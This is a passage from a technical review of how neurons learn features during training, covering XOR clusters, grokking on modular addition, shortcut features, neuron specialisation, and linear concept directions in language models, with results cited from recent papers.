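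While the output is small, the slope of the loss has almost the same size for every example, so each neuron moves nearly as if it were alone. To see where it goes, pair each example with its twin, which has the opposite first two signs and therefore the same label. If the other d − 2 coordinates decide whether the neuron is active, both twins activate it or neither does, and their pushes along the first two coordinates cancel. What remains comes from the rare examples, a fraction of order 1/√d, on which the first two coordinates decide. For a neuron with a positive outgoing weight, this gives

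ds/dt ≈ 0.4 s and do/dt ≈ −0.4 o

where s is its component along μ₁ and o its component along μ₂. For a negative outgoing weight, the two directions trade places. Since s starts at about 1/√d of the neuron's length, it needs about 9 time units at this rate to catch up with the rest of the vector in 1,000 dimensions, and about 17 in a million.

Proving near-independence takes care here, because a crude bound on the other neurons' influence is much larger than this weak pull. Glasgow shows that, along the first two coordinates, most of that influence comes from the same rare examples as the pull, so it stays smaller than the pull for a substantial fraction of the neurons.

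In the second phase, at least a tenth of the neurons point clearly toward each cluster, and the neurons now interact through the loss. Those pointing toward a cluster grow at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss there. If the network's output has the right sign on two clusters but a size of 1 on one and 3 on the other, the neurons for the first cluster grow almost six times as fast as those for the second. This evens out the size of the output across the four clusters.

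Training both layers also helps, because a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights amplify each other. Neurons that have aligned with a cluster grow exponentially and outgrow the others, so it does not matter that many neurons never align with one. The network needs d examples times a power of log d, whereas training in the lazy regime needs about d².

The neurons that matter end up along four directions. As with the two merging ReLU neurons, the final right angles come from the target, not the random initialisation.

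The proof relies on a gap between the classes, which random signs guarantee. With Gaussian inputs, some examples lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, extend the analysis to this case by following four blocks of neurons instead of single neurons, which now grow at different rates. The number of examples is still nearly linear in d. Their bound on the loss falls very slowly, as 1/√(log log d), but the network very probably classifies correctly any input more than a fixed distance from the boundary. Their treatment of the second phase is less complete because it replaces the true gradient with a simplified one and keeps the blocks perfectly balanced.

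### Memorising before generalising

A network that gets fresh examples at every step cannot memorise them. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a fixed set of n examples from Gaussian clouds around the four centres, with a small fraction of the labels flipped. The examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the first gradient step is large compared with the starting weights.

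After that one step, the network classifies every training example as labelled, including the wrong labels, but gets only about half of new examples right. As in early alignment, the step moves each neuron along the labelled sum of the examples that activate it. Averaged over many random neurons, the network then computes roughly a multiple of

(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ) · x

On training example i, the term yᵢ|xᵢ|² outweighs all the others because the examples are nearly perpendicular, so the sum has the same sign as the label. But the rule cannot solve XOR because it is linear.

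Small random differences in the starting weights get the neurons out of this state. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring the flipped labels, each cluster has about 2,500 examples. A random neuron is active on about half of each cluster, but its counts for μ₁ and −μ₁ typically differ by about 35. If the neuron has a positive outgoing weight and slightly more active examples near μ₁, the first step tilts it toward μ₁. All 2,500 examples near μ₁ then activate it, but near −μ₁ only the 1,250 or so that activated it at the start still do, because the neuron has memorised them. The imbalance has grown from 35 to about 1,250, and it keeps pushing the neuron toward μ₁.

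Neurons with negative outgoing weights gain very little along μ₁ and align with μ₂ or −μ₂. The error on new data drops to nearly zero, while the network still fits every wrong label. Researchers first reported this kind of delay between fitting and generalising, called grokking, on arithmetic tasks. The delay can be short here. In one simulation, the neurons had visibly aligned by step 15. Grokking also occurs here without weight decay, which earlier explanations had treated as crucial.

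The theorem covers only the first √n steps, and its conditions together require at least about n⁵ dimensions, or ten billion for 100 examples. Memorising is also not a necessary stage of training. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023), in *Random Feature Amplification*, studied much tighter clusters and stopped training early. Their network fitted every correct training label and did not fit the wrong ones. One large step raised a typical neuron's overlap with a cluster centre from about 1/√d to a constant, and later steps made the neuron perpendicular to the centres of the other class.

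### Why more neurons need not mean more features

In all these cases the neurons end up on four directions, however many neurons there are. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, trace this to a single function of the data. For the logistic loss and very small starting weights, a neuron with incoming vector v and outgoing weight u obeys

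du/dt = G(v) and dv/dt = u ∇G(v), where G(v) = (1/2n) Σᵢ yᵢσ(v · xᵢ)

No other neuron appears in these equations. A neuron moves to increase G if its outgoing weight is positive and to decrease G if it is negative, and its length grows at a rate set by how high or low a value of G it has reached. (The proof uses a slightly smoothed ReLU.)

For XOR with unit-length cluster centres, rotate the coordinates so that the positive clusters lie on the first axis and the negative ones on the second. For a unit vector at angle φ from the first axis, G = (|cos φ| − |sin φ|)/8. G has two equal peaks at the positive clusters and two equal troughs at the negative ones.

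The theorem covers general data. As the starting weights shrink to zero, only neurons aligned with a global extreme of G matter, because all the others grow more slowly. Suppose |G| at a second-best direction is 20% below the maximum. By the time the leading neurons have grown a millionfold, a neuron at that direction has grown about 60,000-fold. Its contribution to the output, which is a product of two weights, is about 250 times smaller than a leading neuron's.

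The extremes depend only on the data, so adding neurons produces more copies of the same features. For tight XOR clusters, 20 neurons have about a 99% chance of capturing all four directions. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained 4,096 neurons, and almost all aligned with those four directions.

They also repeated the experiment with the positive and negative clusters only 60 degrees apart. The neurons again settled on the extremes of G, which are now perpendicular to the other class's clusters and 30 degrees away from the neurons' own clusters. So neurons point straight at their clusters in the ordinary XOR problem because the positive and negative clusters happen to lie in perpendicular directions.

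These theorems cover training only until the weights reach an ordinary size. After that, deflation could in principle let the small neurons learn something else. For XOR, Tsoy and Konstantinov argue that the network instead ends up with only the first four features. Their argument relies on an assumption about how a four-neuron network converges, which they support with simulations.

### Shortcuts and averages

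Learning few features is harmful if they are the wrong ones. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained an image network on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit always matched the photograph's class in training but not in the test. A linear classifier on the network's last-layer features recognised at most about 45% of the photographs, although the same kind of network reaches about 90% on the photographs alone. With a mild penalty on the classifier's weights, accuracy also fell by 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. It did not fall without the penalty, which suggests that training had made the photograph features faint but had not erased them.

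*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a similar effect in Glasgow's setting, with an added third coordinate that agrees with the label except on a fraction λ of the examples. This shortcut is a linear feature, so in 1,000 dimensions with λ = 0.1 its pull starts about 30 times as strong as the XOR feature's. Once the network uses the shortcut to classify most examples confidently, the XOR feature is subject to the gradient starvation described earlier.

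If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, the network misclassifies nearly every example where the shortcut disagrees with the label, even with about as much data as is enough to learn XOR alone. When λ is constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns XOR. It also keeps the shortcut, and the neurons split into separate groups for the two features.

Perpendicular clusters do not guarantee a division of work either. *Feature Averaging*, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), studies two classes, each made up of many clusters, with all the cluster centres perpendicular. Gradient descent turns each neuron toward an average of cluster centres instead of a single one. In XOR the two centres of a class cancel when averaged, but an average of perpendicular centres overlaps with each of them, so it is a useful feature. The feature is fragile because each overlap is small. For ten perpendicular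 centres of length 1, a neuron along their average has an overlap of only 0.32 with each, so shifting an input at one of these centres by 0.32 against the average switches the neuron off. Li and colleagues prove that a network can reach optimal robustness if the training labels identify the individual clusters instead of just the two classes.

### Twenty-five clusters, each with its own rule

In the XOR problem, the cluster alone determines the answer. Abedsoltan and colleagues studied a harder problem, where the network has to recognise the cluster and then apply a rule that holds only in that cluster.

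The main experiment has 25 clusters in 60 dimensions. The first 25 coordinates show which cluster an input belongs to. In cluster c, coordinate c is close to 1 and the other 24 are close to 0. The next 25 vary freely, and the target depends on just one of them, coordinate 25 + c, through a curve such as a sine or a cubic polynomial. The last ten coordinates are irrelevant. A network with 4,096 neurons trains on 500,000 examples from small starting weights, without cluster labels.

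Each cluster has two relevant directions, its mean μ and its predictive direction v. A neuron's specialisation score for a cluster is the length of the part of its weight vector w in the plane of these two, relative to the whole:

S = √((w · μ)² + (w · v)²) / |w|

Abedsoltan and colleagues call a neuron specialised if its score for some cluster is at least 0.9, which puts the neuron within 26 degrees of that cluster's plane. They count only active neurons, the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the total size of the weights. As a control, they randomly rotated each neuron's weights within the first two blocks of coordinates, and almost no neurons passed the threshold.

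A specialised neuron may still respond to inputs from other clusters, because coordinate 25 + c varies there too. The monosemanticity score therefore measures the share of a neuron's squared activation that comes from its own cluster. A neuron that responded equally to all 25 clusters would score 0.04.

A second experiment has 50 clusters in 40 dimensions, with 20 coordinates for the means and 20 for the predictive directions. Because the 50 random predictive directions share 20 dimensions, they overlap, typically by about 0.22. The table gives the share of active neurons that specialised, their mean monosemanticity score, and the squared error on new data, of which label noise accounts for 0.0004. GELU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. In the gated activations ReGLU and SwiGLU, each neuron multiplies two functions of the input, and it counts as specialised only if both of its weight vectors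 align with the same cluster.

| Activation | 25 clusters: specialised | Monosemanticity | Error | 50 clusters: specialised | Monosemanticity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 0.65 | 0.054 | 22% | 0.97 | 0.030 |
| GELU | 78% | 0.44 | 0.023 | 75% | 0.66 | 0.027 |
| ReGLU | 44% | 0.95 | 0.012 | 75% | 0.99 | 0.011 |
| SwiGLU | 58% | 0.67 | 0.005 | 40% | 0.66 | 0.004 |

The gap between ReLU and GELU is smaller than the proportions of specialised neurons suggest. The ReLU network had more specialised neurons than the GELU network, roughly 610 against 330, but they made up a smaller share because it had about 3,900 active neurons and the GELU network had about 430.

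Neurons still specialise when the directions overlap, but the two experiments also differ in other ways, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of orthogonality. Neither the share of specialised neurons nor the monosemanticity score predicts how error varies across activations. GELU has the highest share of specialised neurons in the first experiment and ReGLU has the highest monosemanticity in both, but SwiGLU has the lowest error in both.

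### One set of directions for all clusters

A comparison with the Recursive Feature Machine gives better evidence that local features help. This kernel method learns how much weight to give each input direction, but it uses the same weighting for every input. With one or two clusters, it did about as well as the networks. With more clusters, its lead over an ordinary kernel shrank, and the networks outperformed both.

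Abedsoltan and colleagues then grouped the inputs by which neurons contributed to a trained network's output, and fitted a separate kernel predictor to each group. This method did much better than a single global predictor and nearly as well as one given the true clusters. The neurons had therefore encoded the clusters in a form another method could use, although the researchers had to supply the number of clusters.

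Two theorems support these findings. The first explains why neurons specialise. It assumes K clusters with perpendicular means and predictive directions, the same cubic rule in each, a ReLU network and gradient flow on the average loss. With very small starting weights, each neuron independently increases the size of its correlation with the target, which for a unit weight vector is proportional to the sum over clusters of

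b e^(−b²/2) ρ³

where b is the neuron's overlap with the cluster's mean and ρ its overlap with the predictive direction. A cluster contributes nothing unless both overlaps are non-zero, so the neuron has to combine the two. The cube rewards concentrating on a single cluster, and any mixture of clusters is unstable. The neuron comes to rest with an overlap of 0.89 with one predictive direction and 0.46, in size, with the matching mean.

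Each neuron is equally likely to align with any cluster, so this is the coupon-collector problem again. With 25 clusters, about 200 neurons are enough to keep the chance of missing any cluster to 1%. The theorem covers only early training, while the output is still negligible, and it gives no explicit bound on how long alignment takes. It also concerns only the direction of the weights and does not show that the neurons become monosemantic.

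The second theorem proves that a ReLU network can learn from fewer examples than the Recursive Feature Machine. As K grows, the network's error can approach zero with about K⁷ examples. The Recursive Feature Machine's error does not approach zero if the number of examples grows as any fixed power of K, even if it starts with the ideal global weighting. That weighting is an average over clusters, so it gives all K predictive directions the same weight and doesn't record which direction belongs to which cluster. The kernel method then needs about K^q examples to learn the degree-q part of the rule, and the bounded rules in the theorem have parts of arbitrarily high degree.

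This proof assumes an easier problem than the experiments do, with no noise in the coordinates that identify the cluster and the same rule for every cluster. More importantly, it is about the network that best fits the training data among all networks with limited weights, and no one has shown that gradient descent finds that network. The bound is also loose. For 25 clusters, K⁷ is about six billion, while the experiment used 500,000 examples.

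The gap between the two theorems matters because Abedsoltan and colleagues cite a contrasting 2025 result by Kawata and colleagues. In a similar clustered problem, under different assumptions, a mixture of experts, which has a built-in router and separate subnetworks, detected the clusters, but an ordinary network trained by SGD failed to do so with the same resources.

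## Modular addition, where independent learning is followed by repulsion

Researchers studying modular addition have found that neurons learn independently at first, and that similar neurons later repel each other.

The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and M − 1 and give the remainder after division by M, as on a clock face. With M = 12, 9 + 5 gives 2. The network receives each number as a list of M entries, with a one in that number's position and zeros elsewhere, and it has one output for each possible answer. It trains on some of the M² possible pairs of numbers, and its accuracy on the rest shows whether it has learned to add.

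Modular addition is the standard example of grokking. In *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, Xu (2026) trained 15 networks with M = 71 on 40% of the questions. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training questions by epoch 25 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but passed 50% on the other questions only around epoch 102.

Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that networks solve this task using cosine waves. In a trained network, a neuron's weight for the number a is roughly proportional to cos(2πka/M + φ). The frequency k is the number of complete waves between 0 and M, and the phase φ shifts the wave sideways. For M = 71 there are 35 different frequencies.

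In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) explains how a two-layer network learns features in three stages. In the lazy stage, the output layer fits the training data using the hidden neurons' random responses. In the independent stage, each hidden neuron learns a feature by itself. In the interactive stage, the neurons affect one another, and training shifts toward features the network hasn't yet learned.

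### Why each neuron's gradient depends on that neuron alone

Let fⱼ be the list of neuron j's activations on the n training questions, and let F be the matrix with these lists as its columns. Y contains the correct answers, and V contains the outgoing weights. (F and Y have their averages over the training questions subtracted.) Under the squared loss, the gradient signal that reaches the hidden activations is

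G = (Y − FV)Vᵀ

In the lazy stage F hardly changes, so the output layer is doing ridge regression on fixed features. With weight decay of strength η, it converges to V = (FᵀF + ηI)⁻¹FᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this into G gives

G = η (FFᵀ + ηI)⁻¹ YYᵀF (FᵀF + ηI)⁻¹

All the interactions between neurons are in the two inverse matrices. FᵀF is the neurons' Gram matrix, which lists the dot product of every pair of activation vectors. If these vectors are nearly perpendicular and equally long, the Gram matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, and so is its inverse. If the same holds for FFᵀ, which compares training questions instead of neurons, the signal for neuron j is

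gⱼ ≈ constant × η YYᵀfⱼ

No other neuron appears in this expression. The near-orthogonality behind it is between activation vectors, not weight vectors.

Tian derives this form for random Gaussian hidden weights and a large width, assuming that all inputs have the same length and every pair has nearly the same dot product. The inputs in modular addition almost satisfy this assumption. Two different inputs have an overlap of ½ if they share a number in the same position and 0 otherwise, and for M = 71 only about 3% of pairs share one.

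The width must also be finite. The constant is proportional to 1/K for a network with K neurons, so doubling the width halves the signal, and an infinitely wide network stays in the lazy regime.

Without weight decay, the output layer can fit the training data exactly, which makes the residual, and therefore G, vanish. Weight decay leaves a small error, so a signal of size η still reaches the hidden layer. In Tian's experiments with M = 71, 2,048 neurons and 2,016 training questions, networks grokked with η = 0.0002 but not with η = 0.

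The signal's dependence on η also suggests that the delay should be proportional to 1/η. Xu measured when networks passed 50% on new questions:

| Weight decay η | Epoch at which accuracy on new questions passed 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1,094 (one run) |
| 0.00005 | 312 |
| 0.0001 | 174 |
| 0.0002 | 101 |
| 0.0005 | 102 |

The delay grows as weight decay gets weaker, though less than the rule predicts. Reducing weight decay tenfold from 0.0001 made the delay about six times as long.

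Weight decay is sufficient but not necessary for this signal. If the outgoing weights start small, the signal has the same form, YYᵀF, while the output layer is still learning. With a large learning rate, the hidden neurons can therefore learn something before the residual disappears. Tian also started the outgoing weights at exactly zero, which removes the random part of the early signal. This sped up feature learning, by up to ten times in deeper networks with little data.

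In Tian's experiments with M = 71, both Gram matrices stayed diagonal to within 8% throughout training. This supports the approximation, but small off-diagonal entries don't guarantee that the inverse is nearly diagonal, because many tiny overlaps can add up, as they did in the networks that Demir and Doğan studied. Tian's derivation also assumes that no neuron's activations are a linear combination of the others', which can't be true with 2,048 neurons and only 2,016 questions.

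### An energy with one peak for each frequency

With this signal, each neuron moves so as to increase its own energy,

E(w) = ½ |Yᵀσ(Xw)|²

where X contains the training inputs. To compute the energy, add up the neuron's activations over all the questions with a given answer, do this for every answer, and measure how much the totals differ. The energy is high if the neuron's response depends on the answer. It resembles the utility of a dormant neuron in Alternating Gradient Flows.

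Waves have high energy because of a trigonometric identity. Suppose σ(z) = z², and a neuron's weights are cos(ωa + φ) for the first number and cos(ωb + ψ) for the second, with ω = 2πk/M. Squaring their sum produces the product

2 cos(ωa + φ) cos(ωb + ψ) = cos(ω(a + b) + φ + ψ) + cos(ω(a − b) + φ − ψ)

The first term on the right depends only on a + b, so it is the same for all questions with the same answer. For odd M, the second term cancels when summed over those questions, and the squares of the two cosines add the same amount to the total for each answer. The neuron therefore carries information about the sum, although it has separate weights for the two numbers.

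A neuron does best by using a single frequency. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the shares of its squared length at each frequency, the highest energy it can reach is proportional to

c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …

for odd M. This is 1 for a single frequency and ½ for an equal mixture of two. Moving 1% of the squared length from one frequency to another reduces the energy by about 2%. Tian proves that for quadratic activations and the full set of questions, every local maximum has a single frequency. For odd M the maxima are all equally high, so the random start decides which frequency a neuron learns.

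The phase doesn't affect the energy, so neurons with the same frequency can have different phases. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a network with M = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons covered all 11 frequencies, and that the phases within each frequency were spread almost evenly.

Each neuron's output contains a signal that peaks at the right answer, plus errors that depend on the neuron's phase. When the phases are evenly spread, most of the errors cancel across neurons. For quadratic activations, the only errors left are false peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the peak at a + b, so the right answer has the highest output.

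In this network, about 47 neurons share each frequency. Their incoming weight vectors lie in a single plane, so many of the vectors overlap heavily even though the neurons have different functions. The weight vectors of neurons with different frequencies are perpendicular.

### Two other routes to independent neurons

He and colleagues get independent learning without a lazy stage. They train on the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for assigning a low probability to the right answer. When all the weights are tiny, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, and neither the neurons nor the frequencies within a neuron affect each other. A frequency grows faster if it starts larger and if its incoming and outgoing phases match better, so one frequency usually comes to dominate each neuron.

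Their account of grokking also differs from Tian's. They found that the frequencies were already growing while the network memorised, and that weight decay later removed the weaker ones. In Tian's lazy stage, the hidden layer stays almost random. The two accounts use different losses, so each may be correct for the networks it describes.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, explain the waves by writing the gradient for small weights in terms of the training data's statistics, such as how often each answer occurs with each number. In modular addition, increasing one number by 1 shifts the answer by 1, and waves are the patterns that keep their form under such shifts. Each neuron and each non-zero frequency then evolves separately, to a good approximation.

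In their equations, a frequency has three sizes, one for each input number and one for the output. Each size grows in proportion to the product of the other two, while weight decay shrinks it. If the phases match and all three sizes equal r,

dr/dt = Cr² − λr

where C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. The frequency grows only if r starts above λ/C, so weight decay acts as a filter that removes neurons with no strong enough frequency.

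Wang and colleagues tested different strengths with 80% of the questions in the training set and random labels on a tenth of those:

| Weight decay | Correct training labels | Random training labels | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fitted | Fitted | About 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | Fitted | Fitted | Almost 100% correct |
| 0.0005 | Fitted | Not fitted | Good accuracy |
| 0.001 | Training fails | Training fails | Training fails |

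The overfitting at 0.0001 is benign. At 0.0005 the network also learns to add but forgets the wrong labels.

### How many questions it takes to generalise

Tian's energy function links independent learning to generalisation. On the full set of questions, the function's peaks are waves, which work for any pair of numbers. A training set leaves out some questions, which distorts the function.

A training set of n questions contains about n/M questions for each answer. Random variation in which questions it includes changes the totals for each answer by a fraction of roughly 1/√(n/M). Each peak survives if this distortion is smaller than the loss of energy from mixing in another frequency. Tian proves that all the peaks very probably survive if n is at least of order

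M log M

or about log M questions for each answer. This is a shrinking fraction of all M² questions. In experiments with many values of M, the fraction needed to generalise fell roughly as predicted.

The theorem guarantees that the right peaks exist, but not that training reaches them. It also leaves out the constant that multiplies M log M, which matters in practice. For M = 127, M log M is about 615, but Tian found that even 3,225 questions, a fifth of the total, did not guarantee success. With the Adam optimiser, networks learned waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but at 0.005 they learned features that had much higher energy and did not generalise. So when data are scarce, the highest peaks can correspond to memorising features, and a small learning rate helps the neurons stay near the lower peaks that generalise.

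Waves also require fewer neurons than memorisation. Tian shows that if the weights can be complex numbers, 2M − 2 suitable neurons are enough to compute every sum correctly, while memorising each sum with its own neuron takes M². For M = 71, that is 140 neurons instead of 5,041.

### Repulsion between two similar neurons

As the neurons learn, some of their activation vectors become similar, and the Gram matrix is no longer a multiple of the identity. Take two neurons whose activation vectors have length 1 and overlap c, and ignore the small η. The inverse of their Gram matrix is

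1/(1 − c²) × [1, −c; −c, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. In the formula for G, this replaces f₁ with (f₁ − cf₂)/(1 − c²). If the two neurons are similar, part of the second neuron's activation is subtracted from the first's. If they are perpendicular, nothing changes.

The effect is easier to see if we split the activations into what the neurons share, f₁ + f₂, and how they differ, f₁ − f₂. The inverse matrix multiplies the shared part by 1/(1 + c) and the difference by 1/(1 − c):

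| Overlap c | Shared part multiplied by | Difference multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| 0.64 | 0.61 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 20 |

At an overlap of 0.03, the neurons are practically independent. At 0.95, their differences count about 40 times as much as what they share. The squared loss causes this, as it caused the push that separated the two merged ReLU neurons. But the shared part never disappears or changes sign, so both neurons can still be drawn to the same feature.

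In a larger network, two neurons repel if their activations are still similar after we remove what all the other neurons can jointly reproduce. By Tian's repulsion theorem, the pair's entry in the inverse Gram matrix always has the opposite sign to this remaining similarity. Two neurons can therefore have similar activations without repelling, if the others can jointly reproduce what they have in common.

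### Missing frequencies and the Muon optimiser

Learned features also change the residual. Tian proves that once the network has learned some of the frequencies, the energy has peaks only at the others, which is another case of deflation. If a network with M = 71 has learned 30 of its 35 frequencies, a neuron that is still free can settle only on one of the remaining five. The proof assumes quadratic activations and the full set of questions.

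Without such guidance, covering all the frequencies is another coupon-collector problem. If each neuron learns one of 35 frequencies at random, covering all of them takes about 145 neurons on average.

Tian argues that Muon, a recent optimiser, reduces this number. Muon takes the matrix of weight updates and sets all its singular values to 1. If many neurons are moving in the same direction, that direction would normally dominate the update, but Muon gives it no more weight than a rarer one. In Tian's model, the average number of neurons needed falls from T to at most

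2⁻ᵃT + (1 − 2⁻ᵃ)L

where L is the number of features and a, which is above 1, describes the distribution of starting weights. For 35 equally likely features and a = 2, this is about 63 instead of 145.

The model trains neurons one after another on perpendicular features, which is not how Muon is used in practice. In Tian's experiment with M = 71 and few hidden neurons, Muon reached a lower test loss than Adam. This result fits the theory but could have other causes.

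### Testing the repulsion rule

Xu repeated Tian's experiment with the same M, width and number of training questions. In five networks, Xu picked out the 200 pairs of neurons with the most similar activations and checked whether each pair obeyed the repulsion theorem's sign rule. The table gives medians over the five networks:

| Epoch | Overlap of the 200 most similar pairs | Pairs that obey the sign rule |
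|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 86.5% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 89.5% |
| 175 | 0.40 | 95.5% |
| 250 | 0.59 | 97.0% |
| 300 | 0.64 | 98.5% |

The rule also held in a ReLU network, for 91% of pairs at epoch 100 and all pairs by epoch 500. Xu concludes that repulsion occurs with both activations and becomes observable as training proceeds.

The percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the sign rule is an algebraic identity that holds for any activations, including those of a random network. Xu used a simplified version, which removes what all the neurons, including the pair itself, can reproduce. This is also an identity, because the remaining similarity equals −η² times the pair's entry in the inverse matrix. In exact arithmetic, the agreement would be 100% at every epoch. Rounding errors are a likely reason for the shortfall, as η² is 0.00000004 here. The rise from 86.5% to 98.5% therefore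 doesn't show when repulsion begins.

The most similar pairs of neurons overlapped more as training went on, so any repulsion did not keep them apart. Most of this increase came late. The networks typically reached 99% accuracy on new questions at about epoch 140, before the median overlap of these pairs had reached 0.40. Evidently, the networks could generalise well even as some neurons grew more similar.

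Xu also looked for a sign of repulsion in the weight updates, which would take less computation to monitor. With quadratic activations, the updates collapsed onto two main directions at about epoch 174. A detector for this collapse fired in all 15 networks that grokked and in none of the 15 trained without weight decay. With ReLU activations, it fired in none of the 15 networks, although they also grokked. The collapse is therefore not a general sign of repulsion or of grokking. Even with quadratic activations, it came about 35 epochs after the networks had reached 99% accuracy, so it could not be used to predict grokking.

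### How an average hides similar neurons

In the same networks, the average off-diagonal ratio of the Gram matrix stayed below 4% throughout training, even though the 200 most similar pairs of neurons reached a median overlap of 0.64. A low average ratio therefore does not show that all the neurons are nearly orthogonal.

Both figures can be right because a network with 2,048 neurons has about 2.1 million pairs of neurons. The 200 most similar pairs are about one in 10,000 of these, so even if they were exact copies, they would raise the average overlap by only about 0.0001.

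The average overlap can also be low when similarity is much more widespread. Suppose the neurons are spread evenly over the 35 frequencies. Only about one pair in 35 then shares a frequency, and quadratic neurons with different frequencies have perpendicular activation vectors on the full set of questions. Even if every pair with a shared frequency had an overlap of 0.64, the average over all pairs would be only 0.018. A low average can therefore occur in a network made up of 35 groups of closely related neurons. Testing whether neurons move independently also requires looking at each neuron's closest neighbours.

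Similar neurons are not necessarily redundant, though, since an overlap of 0.64 still leaves an angle of 50 degrees between them. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) estimated the complexity of trained networks in Tian's set-up. They used the local learning coefficient, which reflects how many independent ways of changing the weights also change the loss. By their theory, exact copies of a neuron would not increase this coefficient. The estimated coefficient grew in proportion to the width, even though all the networks generalised, which suggests that the extra neurons in wider networks were not simply copies.

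## Concept directions in language models

The vectors discussed so far have mostly been the weights of single neurons. Researchers who study language models usually look at directions in activation space instead. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and at each layer it represents the text so far as a list of up to several thousand numbers, called its activations. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in this space rather than to a single neuron.

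Whether a concept has a direction depends partly on how one defines the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers reading its activations could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but could tell "my" pieces from "yours" with 99% accuracy.

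The directions for unrelated concepts tend to be almost perpendicular. Training may cause this, but randomly chosen directions in a space with so many dimensions would also tend to be almost perpendicular.

### Why one concept gets one direction

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give a theory in which training causes linear representations. In their model, a text determines some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the next token determines them all. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so the next token could be "king" or "queen".

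The probability of token y after text x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the activation vector at the last layer and g(y) is a vector that belongs to the token, called its unembedding. This means that

ln [P(queen) / P(king)] = f(x) · (g(queen) − g(king))

Gender has a single direction if g(queen) − g(king), g(woman) − g(man) and all the other differences of this kind are parallel.

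Gradient descent pushes the difference vectors toward being parallel because some texts rule tokens out. If a text has already established that the ruler is a woman, the probability of "king" should be zero, so the dot product above has to grow without limit. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the training problem. If the text vectors stay fixed, every difference vector has to separate the same texts, those that settle the concept one way from those that settle it the other way. Gradient descent then turns all the difference vectors toward the direction that separates the two groups with the widest margin.

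The text vectors and the difference vectors also align with each other when both train. In the simplest case there is one of each, u and v, and the loss is L = exp(−u · v). Gradient flow gives

du/dt = Lv and dv/dt = Lu

so u + v grows while u − v shrinks, as the incoming and outgoing components did in deep linear networks. If u and v start perpendicular with length 1, their cosine reaches 0.96 by the time the loss has fallen from 1 to 0.03.

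The theorem for many difference vectors assumes that the vectors all start perpendicular to each other and equal in length, which is approximately true of random vectors in high dimensions. This assumption helps to prove that the vectors become parallel. The theorem covers only a single concept trained alone on a simplified loss.

### Why different concepts become perpendicular

The orthogonality theorem rests on a short calculation. Suppose text A settles royalty and leaves gender open, while text B leaves both open. Text A makes "queen" and "king" more likely than text B does, but it raises both probabilities by the same factor. The odds between them stay the same, so

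(f(A) − f(B)) · (g(queen) − g(king)) = 0

Changing the text so that it determines whether the next word is royal therefore moves the text vector perpendicular to the gender difference. If each concept also has the same direction among the text vectors as among the unembeddings, the unembedding directions for royalty and gender are perpendicular.

Jiang and colleagues make several assumptions:

- Every combination of concepts has a positive probability and its own token.
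- The model has learned the relevant probabilities exactly.
- The two concepts are separated in the graph that records which concepts depend on each other.
- Each concept has a single direction, which is the same for texts and tokens.

The calculation with texts A and B doesn't need the third assumption. In this model, after either text, the odds of "queen" against "king" equal the ratio of the two words' overall frequencies, even if royalty and gender are related. But such a relation can make the fourth assumption false. Suppose women outnumber men among commoners but are outnumbered among royals. A text that leaves both concepts open must then favour "woman" over "man" and "king" over "queen", which is impossible if the two gender differences point the same way.

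In simulations, Jiang and colleagues generated random dependencies among three to seven concepts and trained vectors with as many dimensions as there were concepts. Difference vectors for the same concept had average cosines of at least 0.97. Those for different concepts had cosines near zero, even when the concepts depended on each other. Random vectors in seven dimensions typically have cosines of magnitude 0.38, so training must have produced this orthogonality. The dependencies were only moderate, though, because every conditional probability lay between 0.3 and 0.7.

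Alignment weakened when some combinations of concepts had no token. With 12 concepts, the average cosine for the same concept fell to 0.90 among unembeddings and 0.55 among text vectors.

Jiang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2, a language model with seven billion parameters, on 27 concepts such as singular and plural. Token differences for the same concept were clearly aligned, and those for different concepts were almost perpendicular. The second result only weakly supports the theory, because LLaMA-2's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and random vectors in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.016 in magnitude.

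The alignment is better evidence, though it is much weaker than in the simulations. In one test, which used pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two, differences between text vectors had an average cosine of 0.042 with the matching token differences and 0.011 with the others. Even the larger value is an angle of 87.6 degrees, which is nearly orthogonal. Jiang and colleagues note that real tokens may not correspond neatly to combinations of concepts, that text and token directions may not match perfectly, and that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension. Lee and colleagues add that the theory applies only to the last layer.

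### Storing more features than dimensions

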